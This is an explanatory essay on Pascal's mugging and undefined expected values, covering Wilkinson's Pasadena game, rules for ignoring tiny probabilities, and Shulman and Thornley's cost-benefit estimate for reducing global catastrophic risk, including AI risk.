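Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the expected value of the future may not exist. He explains the problem with the "Pasadena game", in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss wins 2, a first head on the second toss loses 2, and a first head on the third wins 8/3. The prizes continue so that each one multiplied by its probability gives the series

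1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ...

Added in this order, the terms sum to about 0.69. If two losses follow each gain, the same terms sum to about 0.35. Nothing in the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value.

The future could have the same problem. Wilkinson imagines humanity spreading to settlements so far apart that the expansion of the universe eventually isolates them. Each settlement may found others or die out, but a disaster in one can't reach the rest. Larger futures are less likely in this model, but their probability doesn't fall fast enough to offset their size. Weighted by probability, the good futures add up to infinity and the miserable ones to minus infinity. Anyone who gives this model even a tiny probability can't calculate an expected value for any action, including saving a child's life today.

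Wilkinson suggests a repair that sorts the possible futures from worst to best, ignores an equal share of the probability at each end, adds up the value of the rest weighted by probability, and takes the limit of that total as the ignored shares shrink to zero. This makes it possible to compare actions again. But if the future is more likely to be good than bad, the repaired theory is even more demanding than Pascal's mugger, because any increase in the chance that the future happens, however slight, outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now.

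Another solution is to let each extra unit of value count for less as the total becomes extreme. This resembles psychophysical numbing, but the effect could be set to start only at numbers far above today's population, so eight billion deaths could still count a thousand times as much as eight million. Wilkinson accepts that this would work, but wants to show that people who reject it have an alternative.

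### Rules for ignoring tiny probabilities

The simplest defence against Pascal's mugger is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* describes an attempt to set that threshold in a principled way, and notes that the result is still a bit arbitrary.

A more serious difficulty with ignoring tiny probabilities is that the result depends on how people divide up a risk. Suppose a government ignores anything less likely than 1 in a million. It would act on a danger with a 1 in 100,000 chance, but ignore the same danger if an analyst split it into 20 separate causes, each with a 1 in 2 million chance. It would also ignore a machine with a 1 in 2 million chance of disaster each day, although the chance over ten years is about 1 in 550.

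Some worthwhile actions have tiny chances of success. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* quotes an estimate that a volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People may think volunteering is a poor use of time, but they don't usually dismiss it just because the chance is small.

A person could avoid the sharp threshold by giving any claim to control the fate of N people a probability of at most 1 in N before looking at the evidence. The expected number of lives at stake would then never exceed one, however many lives the mugger claimed were at stake. But this rule makes it hard to learn from evidence. In Yudkowsky's later post *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. No evidence a person could gather in a lifetime would overcome a starting probability that low, so the victim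 would have to remain sceptical even if the mugger performed miracles.

### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem by using ordinary probabilities and a limited number of lives. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Ord's estimates for the next century are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. From these, they calculate a combined risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. That gives an average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

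They estimate that $400 billion of precautions over a decade would lower the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Five billion deaths would be at least five ninths of the world's population, so the expected number of American lives saved is

0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000.

At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth about $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces that to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that benefit goes to Americans already alive, which is still more than the cost.

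Imagining a larger future can't inflate this result. Thorstad's argument also barely weakens it. With a 20% risk per century, someone with 40 years left to live would have less than a 9% chance of dying in a later catastrophe, so surviving the first would be worth nearly as much as if there were no later risk. Jones's benchmark similarly uses a 1% risk and gives no weight to future generations.

These calculations can still be wrong for ordinary reasons. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-point estimate by claiming that, across a large set of worlds like this one, the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They think 0.5 points is more likely, but if the true figure were 0.05, the benefit would fall to $323 billion and the programme would no longer be worth the cost. Karnofsky's adjustment also applies, since a rough estimate should move towards what similar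 programmes have achieved. It should change the estimate much less than in the mugging, because it is not extraordinary to claim a benefit of less than twice the cost.

AI safety accounts for only about $10 billion of the $400 billion. At the same value per life, that part would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade.

### Which calculations about AI are vulnerable

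The objection is strongest against calculations in which the size of the future decides the answer, such as Bostrom's with 10^52 lives. It also applies to the claim that work on AI risk is worthwhile however unlikely to succeed. The journalist Dylan Matthews reported hearing that claim at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* says that people should probably stop using such arguments, and that the case for AI safety doesn't need them. Someone who is deeply uncertain whether safety research will work has no reason to put its chance of success at 10^−15. A commenter replied that supporters still need credible evidence that they can change the outcome.

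Wolfers's argument about keeping track of the zeros is only partly vulnerable to this problem. It gives no probability, but the stakes are finite, so a reader can calculate the break-even probability and judge whether it is plausible.

The Pascal's mugging objection doesn't defeat calculations like Shulman and Thornley's, even when one person's contribution has only a minute chance of mattering. If their $400 billion programme reduced the chance of a catastrophe that would kill five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it would cost $80,000 per life saved in expectation. A donor who gave $1,000 would reduce that chance by an average of only 2.5 in a trillion, but at the same cost per life. The donor's probability is tiny only because the programme has so many contributors. Making the donation look better would require evidence that the precautions work, whereas Pascal's mugger could make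 his offer look better just by promising a larger reward.
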